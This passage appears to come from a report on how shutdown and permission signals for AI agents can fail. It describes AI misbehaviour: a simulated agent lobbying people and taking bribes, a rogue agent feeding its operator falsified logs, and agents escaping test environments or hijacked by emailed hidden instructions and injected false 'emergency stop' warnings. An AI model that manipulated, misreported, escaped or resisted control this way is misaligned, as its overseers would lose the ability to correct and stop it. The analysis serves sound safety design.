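A standing permission fails if the agent can produce valid signatures, wherever the designers put the check. Theft is often the easiest way to get a key, because many organisations keep keys in ordinary files. Sambrook and Sovio describe a widely used framework for AI agents that lost its private keys in under five minutes in early 2026, after an attacker emailed it hidden instructions. An operations centre can avoid this by keeping its key in a dedicated chip, but it would still have to make sure the agent can't get the centre's software to request signatures on the agent's behalf.

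The other route is to break the signature scheme. Wang and colleagues calculate that guessing a 256-bit key would take about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years, even if each of the world's 8 billion people contributed a fast 128-core processor. They conclude that cryptography protects against an AI of any intelligence, as long as the scheme's mathematical assumptions are correct and nobody leaks the keys.

That figure applies to an attacker who can only guess. For a signature scheme based on elliptic curves, the best published methods for ordinary computers find a 256-bit key in about 2¹²⁸ steps instead of 2²⁵⁶. That many steps is still far out of reach, but the difference shows how much work a mathematical discovery can save. An AI can't make a hard problem easy, but it may discover that this one is easier than people thought. Because the public key sits in the factory, an agent could study it for years.

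AI systems have begun to make such discoveries. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, attacked a signature scheme called HAWK in July 2026. In a few hours on a single server, it took two public keys that served as a challenge for researchers and recovered keys that could sign messages. HAWK was only a candidate for standardisation by NIST, the US standards agency, so the result affected no deployed system. But the attack turned public keys into the ability to sign, which Holtman's agent must be unable to do.

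In November 2026, Anthropic published results found by AI that bear on ML-DSA, a NIST signature standard meant to withstand quantum computers. Ryan (2026) reports in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that some organisations have started to sign software with ML-DSA. The standard relies on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. It uses lattices with extra algebraic structure to save computing time, and the attack in Anthropic's results exploits that structure.

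A panel of cryptographers reviewed the attack in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The attack requires a large quantum computer, and against ML-DSA as standardised it is far slower than existing attacks, which were already infeasible. Breaking even the smallest version would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The attack has an advantage only when *n*, the size of each structured component, is very large, but ML-DSA keeps *n* at 256 and gains strength by adding components. The panel expects improvements to the attack soon but doesn't know whether they will make the standards easier to break. Anthropic reported no better attacks for ordinary computers, and none on lattices without the extra structure.

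Ryan advised organisations that use the NIST standards to do nothing for now, because a mistake in a rushed change would be the greater risk. Ryan thought NIST was best placed to decide what the results mean for its standards, and expected that decision to take weeks or months.

Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that on 2 December three US government bodies disclosed that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. The three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but one of them, the National Security Agency, urged the owners of classified and military networks to move faster to quantum-resistant methods. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, found this advice surprising because those methods are all relatively new. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that the government won't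 say which cryptography is affected. Someone who has already built a signature check into a factory therefore can't tell from the announcement whether the check is still secure.

Signatures have one advantage over encryption here. An attacker can record encrypted files today and read them once someone breaks the scheme, but a permission forged in 2035 can't keep a factory running in 2027. A signature scheme only has to stay secure until it is replaced, so the designers need to be able to replace it. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) treats this ability as a requirement for hardware as well as software.

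Making the check replaceable is hard to reconcile with making it impossible to alter. If the factory can accept a new check, it needs a way to verify that the new check is genuine. If it relies on a signature from the old scheme, anyone who breaks that scheme can install their own check.

As a precaution, designers can install two signature schemes from the start, based on different mathematics, as CIRG recommends for cryptography in general. If the factory runs on a standing permission, it should continue only if both signatures are valid, so that an attacker has to break both schemes. For a stop command, requiring both signatures would let a fault in either scheme block a genuine order, so designers who worry more about missed stops than false ones should let either signature stop the factory. They could also add an expiry date like the one in Tegmark and Omohundro's mortal AI, which would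 still work after both schemes had failed because it depends on a clock instead of a secret.

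## Whom would such a system obey?

Even if nobody can break the signature scheme, a signature check only ensures that the agent obeys someone who has the key. Holtman's agent, which takes its goal from an input terminal, has no preference about who that is. Under a safety property called S2, it is indifferent to "who or what controls" the terminal's future signals.

To state S2 exactly, Holtman compares two worlds that differ only in how the terminal is controlled. A state of the world is again (i, p, x), where i is the current goal signal, p is the previous one and x is everything else. If the agent takes action a, the probability of the next state is a product of two factors (p′, the new "previous signal", is always i):

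P₁(i′, p′, x′ | i, p, x, a) = T₁(i′ | i, p, x, a) × Q(x′ | i, p, x, a)

P₂(i′, p′, x′ | i, p, x, a) = T₂(i′ | i, p, x, a) × Q(x′ | i, p, x, a)

Q describes the rest of the world and is the same in both. T₁ and T₂ describe what the terminal will send next, and they can differ in any way at all. Write π₁ and π₂ for the agent's best policies in the two worlds. S2 then requires that, in every state,

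π₁(i, p, x) = π₂(i, p, x)

In the factory, T₁ might describe a world where the overseer controls the terminal and will probably upload "shut down" at noon. T₂ might describe one where a thief has copied her key and will upload "load the parts onto my lorries". If everything else is the same this morning, the agent does the same thing this morning in both worlds. The proof relies on condition C2, that the signals affect the rest of the world only through the agent's actions.

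This happens because the balancing term compensates the agent for any change of goal. If the agent expected a reward of 1,000 from its old goal that afternoon, it still expects 1,000 whether the thief's goal is worth 50 or a million. Without the term, the agent would have a reason to manipulate people into uploading a goal with an infinite reward, and to help any thief who planned to upload one.

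A companion property, S1, covers what happens after an upload. Like other agents with an indifference correction, this one plans as if its current goal will never change, so it pursues the most recently uploaded goal, no matter who uploaded it.

S2 also leaves the agent with no reason to guard the key. Suppose it sees the thief copying the overseer's key card, and sounding the alarm would take as long as making one part. Under S2, its best action is the same as it would be if the alarm had no effect on who controls the terminal. The alarm would then only waste time, so the agent keeps making parts. The designers could add "protect the key" to the normal goal, but then, as with the safety zone, the agent would have to judge people, here by telling a thief from a locksmith.

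The property is narrower than it sounds, though. If the thief also drains the furnace fuel, x changes and the agent will change its plans. In the simulation where people might attack the factory, the agent that lobbied to delay an upload also satisfied S2.

### When people reverse a good decision

Holtman extends the story of the simulated car factory to show what this indifference means for the people outside it. They become worried about global warming and upload a goal that penalises petrol cars. The agent doesn't interfere when they later change their minds, upload the petrol goal again and go back to driving petrol cars, even though this raises the risk of runaway warming.

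It doesn't encourage them either, although the petrol goal offers more reward. With five time steps left, and ignoring the small discount on later rewards, ten electric cars a step are worth 50 under the electric goal, and ten petrol cars a step are worth 100 under the petrol goal. The balancing term subtracts the extra 50 when the petrol goal arrives.

Holtman considers this the correct behavior, since the design is meant to leave people in control. It makes the agent safer, but makes the world safer only indirectly. Blocking the second upload might have been better, but an agent that blocks uploads it considers harmful would also have blocked the first one if it had been wrong about petrol.

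Holtman calls the agent's behavior "bureaucratic blindness" and compares the agent to a government agency that grants solar-panel subsidies until the policy changes, even if its staff know the grants are failing. In one simulation, the agent stops production to build extra equipment for petrol cars just before people switch to electric ones, and never uses the equipment.

Most people want a civil service to have some of this indifference to who is in charge, since it should work for whichever party wins the election. They would also hope that officials notice when a new minister has taken office at gunpoint. The agent would not distinguish between someone who seized control of its shutdown signal by force and someone who held it legitimately.

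### Having the key and having the right to use it

Having a key is a physical fact, and anyone who has it can produce a valid signature, whether or not contracts, job descriptions and laws permit them to use it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in the protocols that AI agents use to identify themselves. These protocols can establish that an agent had technical authorisation to act, but not under what legal authority it acted or whether anyone validly granted that authority. Likewise, when a person sends an agent a signed command, the signature can establish that they had technical authorisation to send it, but not what legal authority they had or whether it was validly granted.

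Theft is the obvious way for someone to hold the key without having authority. A thief who copies the overseer's key leaves her with the original, so the factory now has two key-holders. If she uploads "make parts" and the thief uploads "load the lorries", the agent follows whichever instruction came last, and they could keep overruling each other indefinitely. Designers usually provide a way to cancel a key and install another. But if the key itself can authorise the change, whoever acts first locks the other out, and the thief can act first because the thief knows about the theft before she does. Cancelling a key should therefore require a different key that is kept somewhere else, and someone must be trusted to hold it.

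An insider can misuse the system without stealing a key. Suppose a shift manager holds a key for emergencies and uses it to halt the factory during a pay dispute. His signature is the same one he would have produced in a real fire. The designers can restrict what his key does, for instance by letting it stop the factory but not upload goals, though they can't control why he uses it. A log of signed messages can be used afterwards to identify whose key it was, which may deter him but won't reverse the shutdown.

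Possession of the key and authority over the factory can also separate without any wrongdoing. If the company sells the factory, authority passes to the new owner under the contract, but only the old owner can stop the factory until somebody hands over the key. If two boards of directors both claim to run the company, an honest engineer may not know whom to give the key to. A court can settle the dispute, perhaps in a few months, but somebody has to control the factory in the meantime.

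Blycha and colleagues propose to narrow the gap between control and authority with a legal registry that would tie each AI system to an identified legal person. Software would check the system's actions against cryptographically linked legal instruments, applying the law in force at the time. Updating the registry after a sale could then transfer both control and authority. However, anyone who can alter the registry would be a more powerful kind of key-holder, and Blycha and colleagues leave open how the registry would be governed.

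### Requiring several signatures

The shift manager is less dangerous if he can't act alone. In a k-of-n scheme, n people hold keys and the system acts only if at least k of them sign. The designers can give each person a separate key and count the signatures, or they can split a single key into shares.

In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a simple way to split a key. Suppose the key is 7. Someone picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 4x, and gives each of three holders one point on it: (1, 11), (2, 15) or (3, 19). Any two holders can draw the line through their points and read off the 7. One holder alone learns nothing useful, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Using a parabola instead of a line requires three holders, because it takes three points to determine the curve. Real schemes do the arithmetic with remainders,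 as RSA does, so that a single share doesn't rule out any value of the key.

Reassembling the key exposes the whole key to the computer that does it. Threshold signature schemes avoid this. Each holder uses a share to compute part of a signature, and the parts combine into a valid signature without anyone reassembling the key.

Stopping and restarting don't have to need the same number of signatures. A false stop usually loses some output, while a wrongful restart could put a faulty agent back in charge of the cranes. Suppose five people hold keys. When needed, each is unreachable 10% of the time, and each key has a 1% chance of falling into the wrong hands in a given year, either because of a thief or because its holder turns bad. If these events are independent, the risks are:

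| Signatures needed | Chance that too few holders are reachable | Chance in a year that enough keys are in the wrong hands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20 |
| 3 of 5 | 1 in 117 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5 of 5 | 2 in 5 | 1 in 10 billion |

If one signature stops the factory and three restart it, somebody will almost always be available to stop it in an emergency. But each year there is a 1-in-20 chance that a thief or a disgruntled holder can stop it too, and can do so again after every restart until the others cancel the key. Restarting is well protected against misuse but will occasionally have to wait for a third holder. This arrangement is reasonable for a factory that makes parts. It is less suitable for a factory that also heats the town, or for a hospital's power supply, because a false stop there might kill someone. In those cases the designers may prefer to require two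 signatures for a stop.

Assuming that the key holders act independently makes these schemes look more secure than they are. One well-written phishing email might fool all five holders. If they all work for the same company, a single order from its leadership could make them all sign, so five keys may offer little more protection than one.

With a standing permission, requiring more signatures makes the factory easier to stop. If it needs three of five signatures to keep running, any three holders can stop it by refusing to sign. To let a single holder stop it, the designers would have to require all five signatures, but with the figures above, at least one holder would be missing 41% of the time, so a separate stop key is a better solution.

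None of this changes the agent's indifference. It obeys any three holders as readily as it obeyed one, including three who have conspired.

### Rules that refer to legitimacy

Companies that train language models give them rules about whose instructions to follow. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, as published in January 2026, recognises three kinds of "principal": Anthropic itself, the businesses that build products on Claude, and users. Anthropic wants Claude not to undermine its principals' ability to correct, retrain or shut it down. If principals disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say. Anthropic says this is because current laws and norms make it responsible for Claude, not because it has any special wisdom. Claude should be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, and examine requests to loosen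 its behaviour more closely than requests to be careful.

Under the constitution, Claude should also stop helping and become passive if it has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights (the numbers that make up the model) or that someone at Anthropic is training it without authorisation. Even then, it shouldn't deceive people, sabotage their work, escape, or resist shutdown or retraining.

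Claude's judgement about whether someone is legitimate therefore affects whether it works for them, but not whether it lets them stop it. This is similar to requiring one signature to stop a system and several to restart it. But anyone who can fake strong evidence of a theft could get Claude to stop working for its rightful users, and a real thief could retrain Claude until it cooperated.

The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rely more on the channel. OpenAI's fundamental rules rank first, followed by system messages, developer instructions and user instructions. A message's rank depends on the channel it arrives through, so a user who claims to work for OpenAI still has only a user's authority. Text in a file or on a web page has no authority by default. The Spec also bars the model from adopting shutdown evasion as a goal in itself.

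Ranking messages by position requires little judgement about people, though the model still has to work out what an instruction means and whether it conflicts with a higher one. It also shares the main weakness of a key, because someone who runs stolen weights on their own computers can write the system and developer messages and put them in the right positions. Anthropic's rule is meant for this case, but it requires the model to weigh evidence about events outside the conversation, and a thief who controls everything the model reads also controls most of that evidence.

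The case for a plain key is that people can predict and check what the system will do. Engineers can send one command signed with the right key and another signed with the wrong one, and see whether the system stops only for the first. An impostor without the key can't shut the system down, however persuasive he is. The agent also doesn't judge whether a correctly signed command is legitimate. An agent allowed to judge legitimacy might conclude that its overseer has forfeited her authority, and if stopping would frustrate its goal, it has a motive to reach that conclusion just when she wants to shut it down.

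The case against relying on a key alone is that it works equally well for a usurper. People who seize power normally need the cooperation of soldiers, clerks and engineers, some of whom refuse. An agent that checks only signatures would never refuse, so someone who captured the operations centre would have its full cooperation almost immediately.

The harm a usurper can do depends on what the key controls. One who can only stop the factory does limited harm, while one who can upload goals or renew a standing permission gains a working factory. The argument for obeying whoever holds the key, legitimate or not, is therefore much stronger for a stop command than for anything that keeps the agent working.

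### Who would hold a national kill switch

In 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents acted against their operators' wishes, governments began to argue about who should hold the means of shutting down an AI and who should have the authority to use it. Lawmakers wanted "kill switches", but Frazier (2026) writes in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when using them would be justified.

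The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would leave the switch with companies but let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. It applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. The operator would have to maintain the ability to shut the system down. After determining that a serious incident had occurred, the Secretary could order a shutdown or a milder measure in proportion to the incident. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but wouldn't need their agreement.

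The bill comes close to letting the Secretary order a shutdown alone. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to comply in the meantime, and the request would fail if the Secretary didn't answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Because the company would still have possession of the system, the bill backs the Secretary's authority with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an order.

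The bill also counts interference with a "lawful instruction" to shut down as an incident. The Secretary and the courts would decide what is lawful, whereas Anthropic's rule on theft requires the AI system to decide.

The order might not apply to the kind of event that prompted the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began during an internal test with a model OpenAI hadn't released, but the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties. At the end of November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Representative Ted Lieu, one of its two sponsors, wanted Congress to pass it before the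 session ended.

In September, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order telling California agencies to draft AI safety rules that include a kill switch, an idea he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The British government rejected calls for a switch that month. The objection quoted in the headline of *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) is that the danger would come from systems created in the United States. A British minister with a switch would have authority over those systems only to the extent that someone subject to British law could turn them off.

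Even within one country, the person with authority to order a shutdown may not know who can carry it out. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, call whoever has the technical control to do so the "intervention owner", and point out that this may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI system. Officials would have to find out where an incident is coming from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to contact them. If an agent has escaped from its test environment, several intervention owners might have to act together.

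*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer that licenses a model to a mid-sized firm, which adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented space in a data centre. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and creates login credentials that nobody has a full list of. The developer has no control over the adapted agent. The firm does, but sees no reason to act because the agent is feeding it falsified logs. The data centre's operator could switch off the machines but might be unwilling or hard to reach, and getting a court order would take time.

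The next step would be to cut the agent off from the internet. That means reaching every company that carries its traffic, because one missed connection could keep it online. Stopping the agent would then, in effect, require all n signatures, which is the least reliable arrangement for an emergency.

Cutting the electricity comes last, and Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do it quickly. It might not work anyway, because on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. If the companies involved won't act voluntarily, the realistic route to a shutdown is through the courts. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. Their analysis covers only agents that can't quickly move elsewhere.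 If an agent can restart on other computers before officials detect it and issue an order, cutting the power is unlikely to stop it, whoever has the authority to do so.

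## What happens when the signal is accidental, forged or coerced?

Even when everyone agrees on who may stop the factory, it can receive a stop signal that no authorised person freely chose to send. A fault or a slip can produce one by accident, an outsider can forge one, and someone can threaten the overseer into sending one. Only some of these cases can be detected from the signal alone.

| What caused the signal | Can the system detect this from the signal? |
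|---|---|
| A crushed cable touched a live wire | Usually, if a second cable disagrees or the signal needs a signature |
| The overseer leaned on the button | No |
| An outsider sent a stop message without the key | Yes, because the signature check fails |
| A thief used a stolen key | No |
| The overseer signed under threat | No, unless she can mark the message |

Redundancy catches many faults, but it doesn't help with accidental presses, because bumping the button sends the same signal down every cable. A hinged cover over the button makes accidental presses rarer but slows down intentional ones.

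Authentication can block forged commands from outsiders if something other than the agent checks them. Chepuri and Srivastava tried to redirect simulated robots by feeding false instructions to the language models that planned their missions. The models followed them in 109 of 240 trials, and a separate signature check rejected the resulting action every time.

Asking the model itself to do the checking works much less well. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) tested four vision-language models, each controlling a simulated household robot. Each model received a picture of the room, a task and a transcript of the robot's microphone audio. The researchers inserted short false warnings such as "emergency stop" into the transcript. With the five most effective warnings, the robot halted in 67.6% of trials on average. When the prompt told the model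 to obey only registered voices, the robot still halted in 57.8%. The model couldn't tell whose voice it was, since it received only a transcript of the audio.

### Letting the channels vote

To guard against faults, the designers can run several stop lines from the button and let them vote. Suppose each line has a 1% chance of reporting a press that didn't happen, and a 1% chance of missing one that did. Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018) lists the arrangements that the process industries use most:

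| Lines that must report a press | Chance of a false stop when nobody presses | Chance of a missed stop when somebody does |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One of two | 0.0199 | 0.0001 |
| Two of two | 0.0001 | 0.0199 |
| Two of three | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

With one-of-two voting, a single faulty line can cause a false stop, so the probability of one is 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199. A missed stop requires both lines to fail, so its probability is 0.01² = 0.0001. Two-of-two voting swaps these two probabilities. With two-of-three voting, either mistake requires at least two lines to be wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003.

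The trade-off between stopping reliably and avoiding false stops is general. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) gives the example of a pipeline with two safety valves, one after the other. Either valve can cut off the flow in an emergency, but either can also cut it off by closing by mistake. If any M of N channels can stop a system, at least N − M + 1 of them must avoid a false reading to prevent a false stop. For example, if any two of five channels can stop it, at least four must avoid a false reading.

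Which mistake matters more depends partly on how often a stop is really needed. Suppose someone makes a genuine press at one check in 1,000. Compared with two-of-two voting, one-of-two voting lowers the chance of a missed stop by 0.0198 at that check and raises the chance of a false stop by 0.0198 at each of the other 999. It is therefore better only if a missed stop is more than 999 times as bad as a false one. A missed stop is probably that much worse if it could kill a technician, but not if it would only spoil a batch of parts.

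Ye complains that safety engineers often concentrate on missed stops and ignore false ones. IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries, requires them to set a maximum rate of false stops for every safety function. False stops interrupt production, and people can make dangerous mistakes while investigating them and restarting the process. Operators who stop trusting a safety function may also bypass it, sometimes permanently, so that it no longer stops the process when it should.

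### When one cause affects every channel

The figures in the table assume that the lines fail independently, but real equipment often doesn't. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. For dangerous failures that nobody would notice until a test or an emergency, it estimated the share that came from a cause affecting several components at once. It suggested 15% for instruments that measure pressure, level, temperature and flow, where the industry's data handbook had assumed 6%, and 12% for shutdown valves, where the handbook had 5%. The installations varied a great deal, and some had no such failures in certain types of equipment.

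Suppose each stop line misses a press with probability 0.01, and 15% of those misses have a cause that disables all the lines. The chance that all the lines fail together from such a cause is then 0.0015. One-of-two voting misses a press with probability 0.0015 + 0.0085², or about 0.0016, which is 16 times the figure in the table. Adding a third or fourth line could not bring this below 0.0015, because the shared cause would disable those lines too.

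HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, recommends making shared causes of failure rarer through diverse technology, independent utilities, separate maintenance and testing, and physical separation. In the factory, one stop line could carry a voltage, and another, along the opposite wall, could carry air pressure from its own compressor. Different technicians would service the two lines so that one person's misunderstanding couldn't disable both.

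An attacker can also be the common cause of several warnings. In Steinberg and Gal's simulation, repeating a false warning made the robot little more likely to stop, but adding a different one often made it much more likely. One model halted in 46% of trials when it received the same warning twice and in 90% when it received two different ones. Two other models showed a similar pattern, while the fourth hardly changed. In their explanations, the models often combined the warnings, citing for example both a stop command and a crack in a beam. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treated different warnings as independent evidence of an emergency. That is sound when the warnings are independent, but here a single cheap loudspeaker could have produced them all. Similarly, if a smoke detector, a camera and a microphone all report through one network, somebody who breaks into that network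 can forge all three signals.

### Duress codes

A coerced signal comes from the right person with the right key, so neither voting nor a signature check will detect it. A rival might force the overseer to stop a factory that is working well, or somebody who profits from a dangerous agent might force her to keep it running.

If the factory runs until it receives a stop command, a coercer who wants it to keep running only has to keep the operator away from the button. She sends no command, so she can't use one to give a warning. If the factory instead needs a permission that she renews at the start of each shift, the coercer needs her to act, and she can use the renewal to call for help.

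A duress code lets a person signal that she is being coerced. *Panic Passwords* (Clark and Hengartner, 2008) describes the version used in burglar alarms. The owner has an ordinary code, say 1234, and a panic code, such as 1243. Both appear to turn the alarm off, but the panic code also alerts the police. The alarm doesn't have to detect whether the owner is frightened, because the code she enters indicates it. This suits a signal-based definition well, since the specification can list the two codes and what should follow each without referring to her state of mind.

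Clark and Hengartner assume that the coercer knows how the scheme works but not which code is which. Knowing that a panic code exists isn't enough to defeat it, since the owner can still choose which code to enter. But he can make her write down both codes and pick one at random, which gives him the ordinary code half the time. He can also make her use both, which helps if he needs the ordinary code to work only once, like a robber at a cash machine that gives out marked notes in response to the panic code. It doesn't help a burglar, because a single use of the panic code brings the police. If the codes are easy to reset, he can make her reset them instead.

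In the factory, these weaknesses matter less when a coercer wants the factory to stop. He can see whether the cranes are moving, so a panic code can't fake a stop. But it can stop the factory and silently alert the operator's colleagues, who can restart it when she is safe. Forcing her to enter both codes doesn't help him, because one of them still raises the alarm.

A coercer who wants the factory to keep running needs only one genuine permission, which he can get by making the overseer enter both codes. For the cash machine, Clark and Hengartner propose locking the account whenever someone enters two different valid codes within a set time, in either order. The factory could likewise stop if it receives both codes in one shift. The lock works at a cash machine because the robber has to leave, but a coercer who can hold the overseer for days could wait, so restarting the factory should require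 somebody in another place.

The designers also have to decide what the factory should do when it receives only the panic version of a permission. If it stops at once, the coercer learns that the victim used the panic code and may hurt her. If it carries on until help arrives, a dangerous agent gets more time. Faking a breakdown after ten minutes might satisfy a coercer who didn't know the factory was designed to do this. Clark and Hengartner found no general way to produce false responses that a persistent coercer would believe.

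Panic codes can also cause accidents. If the code is 1243, someone typing 1234 could easily enter it by mistake. One of Clark and Hengartner's schemes uses five dictionary words as the ordinary password. Any other five dictionary words signal duress, and anything else is invalid, so many typing errors should be rejected instead of raising a false alarm. The user also never runs out of panic passwords, however many times a coercer makes them try again.

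All of these schemes rely on a receiver that isn't working with the coercer, which is a serious limitation if the coercer is the agent. Suppose the factory agent threatens to let a furnace overheat unless the overseer renews its permission. If the agent can read the rules for checking codes, it will know which code she used. The check would have to run on hardware that the agent can't inspect, and the alert would have to travel over a line that the agent doesn't control.

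### Putting pressure on the agent

Someone who can't influence the overseer might bribe or threaten the agent instead, as the Bribal Cat does in Holtman's simulated car factory. The agent refuses a bribe of four cars, worth 2 each, but accepts six, so it must value its indifference correction at between 8 and 12. With a penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function, it accepts no fewer than 5,006 cars.

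In this example, the penalty also makes the agent much easier to extort. Suppose somebody threatens to delete the correction unless the agent hands over two cars, worth 4, and that paying would end the threat. Without the penalty, the agent would lose about 10 if the attacker carried out the threat, so it pays only if it considers this at least 40% likely. With the penalty, it would lose about 10,010, so it pays if the chance is above 4/10,010, or roughly 1 in 2,500. The penalty raises the price of a bribe about 800 times, but an extortionist's threat needs to be only a thousandth as credible. A smaller penalty would make the agent harder to extort but easier to bribe.

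An agent that expects a bribe can try to influence the button before anyone offers the bribe. Holtman's agent predicts the future perfectly, so it knows that the Cat will appear with a bribe just before the third time step. In one simulation, it spends the first two steps lobbying people to press the button sooner, then takes the bribe. The lobbying puts its altered successor in a position that scores well under the original reward function. The agent is normally indifferent to when the button is pressed, but not once it expects to lose the correction.

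Holtman thinks designers could probably reward the agent for raising an alarm when it expects to lose its reward function. Even without such a reward, an agent under attack might call for help if that would make the attack less likely to succeed. But this applies only to threats, because an agent that would rather have the six cars has no reason of its own to report the offer. Holtman says that how to make an agent fail gracefully once an attack succeeds remains an open problem.

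### When in doubt, stop

One-of-two voting stops the factory even if only one of the two stop lines signals a press. This applies the rule "when in doubt, stop" mechanically. The rule is easy to follow when stopping is harmless. Soares and colleagues give the easy case of an agent that runs on a single computer and has had little contact with the outside world. It can save its state to disk and turn off the power, and if the signal was false, someone can turn it back on.

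The rule is dangerous in the middle of an operation. A crane may be holding a load above a walkway, or a furnace may be half empty of molten metal. Engineers have long had to deal with this in ordinary machines, and the standard for the electrical equipment of machinery, IEC 60204-1, distinguishes three categories of stop:

- **Category 0** cuts the power to the moving parts at once.
- **Category 1** brings the machine to a controlled halt under power, then cuts the power.
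- **Category 2** brings it to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, depending on which is safer for the machine. A heavy spinning drum may need category 1, because a powered motor can brake it faster than friction would. Category 2 isn't allowed, since a fault could set the machine moving again.

These categories work because a machine usually comes to rest within seconds and its designers know what rest looks like. An agent with long-running projects is harder to stop. Soares and colleagues ask whether an agent that has begun a building should take it down again after the shutdown button is pressed, which would mean keeping parts of the agent active for hours or days. They also worry that an agent might follow the wording of a rule requiring it to dispose of dangerous materials but defeat the rule's purpose, as a factory agent would if it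 poured its acid into the river.

Holtman suggests separating the agent's affairs from everyone else's, perhaps using something like property rights. The designers could then define stopping as reducing motion and energy use in whatever the agent owns. This settles what to do about the cranes, but other cases remain unclear. Holtman imagines a hobby club that the agent has set up and subsidises, where people enjoy building engines for its cars. After a button press the agent would presumably stop paying, but it isn't obvious that it should close the club.

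Alternatively, the signal could carry instructions. Holtman argues that designers don't need to describe a perfect shutdown in advance if the agent will quickly accept a new goal, because the new goal can list the steps the situation requires. The overseer might tell the factory's agent to finish the pour, lower the loads and leave one furnace warm. This is easier than foreseeing every emergency, but somebody has to write the instructions during the emergency. A forged list of instructions can also do more harm than a forged stop. A plain stop button is still worth having for emergencies that leave no time to write instructions.

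The designers can also make the response depend on how sure the system is of the signal. Feldgoise and colleagues, who compare AI kill switches with the automatic shutdown systems in refineries, point out that an operator can disconnect a single chip or an entire data centre, and that broader measures tend to cause more disruption. When the stop lines disagree, the factory could finish the lifts in progress, begin no new ones and call the overseer. A false signal would then delay some work without dropping anything. This rule suits cranes better than an immediate halt, but it assumes that finishing a lift is safe, which would be false if the overseer pressed the button because the agent was about to set a load down on somebody.

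### What is lost if the system may refuse

A system that could recognise and ignore bad signals would avoid most of these problems, but making a system distrust its signals can also make it miss genuine ones. When Steinberg and Gal told four models to treat everything from the microphone as unreliable, false warnings halted the robot in 11.7% of trials, down from 67.6%, but all four models responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. A false warning and a real one can be identical as text, so the instruction suppressed both.

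Telling the models to check warnings against the camera worked better for some hazards than others. The average rate fell to 30.6%, though one model's rose from 45% to 71%. A camera can show that there is no spill on the floor, but not whether a motor is overheating inside. Some defences also replaced stopping with another disruption. Under the sceptical prompt, one model rarely stopped, but in 88% of trials it spent its turn acknowledging the warning instead of continuing the robot's task. It often stalled like this even when there was no attack. These tests used 2025 models with prompts as the only defence. Better models may judge warnings more accurately, but they would still need some evidence besides the wording of the warning.

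An attacker could also exploit the system's ability to refuse signals. Someone who wants the factory to keep running could repeatedly send the system clumsy forgeries. If it learns from experience, it would then have good reason to dismiss the next signal, which may come from the overseer.

Suppose the factory receives 20 bad stop signals a year and one genuine one, and that the agent can screen out 90% of the bad signals while wrongly refusing 5% of the genuine ones. It would avoid 18 false stops a year but miss one genuine stop every 20 years. Many factory owners would accept that, but the 5% is an average over ordinary conditions, and the overseer is most likely to press the button when something has gone wrong with the agent. If the same model runs the cranes and judges the signals, a fault that damages its control of the cranes may also damage its judgement. This is another common cause,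 and it could push the chance of refusal far above 5% when she most needs the button to work.

A signature check also refuses signals, but it's a fixed rule that engineers can test while the factory is working normally. If the check runs outside the agent, a fault in the agent's goal doesn't make it less reliable. The agent's own suspicions can still be useful if they can't cancel a stop. The agent could report a possible forgery after stopping, or hold off on new work when a standing permission looks wrong. Acting on these suspicions causes some extra false stops, and anyone who can trigger them can waste production time.

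The designers can limit that waste by requiring stricter checks for larger shutdowns. Ordinary emergency buttons have no password, because the first person to see an accident may be a visitor. If every stop required a signature, that visitor couldn't stop the machine. The factory could have an open button beside each crane that stops only that crane, and require a signature to shut down the whole site. A visitor could then save someone trapped under a load, while a prankster who pressed the same button would stop only that crane.

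## How do present AI systems respond to shutdown signals?

Unlike the agents in the formal models, which have a press event written into their goals, a language model learns any tendency to stop when told from its training. Developers train it on text, then reward it for following instructions and finishing tasks. A shutdown signal usually reaches the model as a few words in its input, alongside its task instructions. Its program doesn't define what counts as a press, so people have to send it signals and record what it does.

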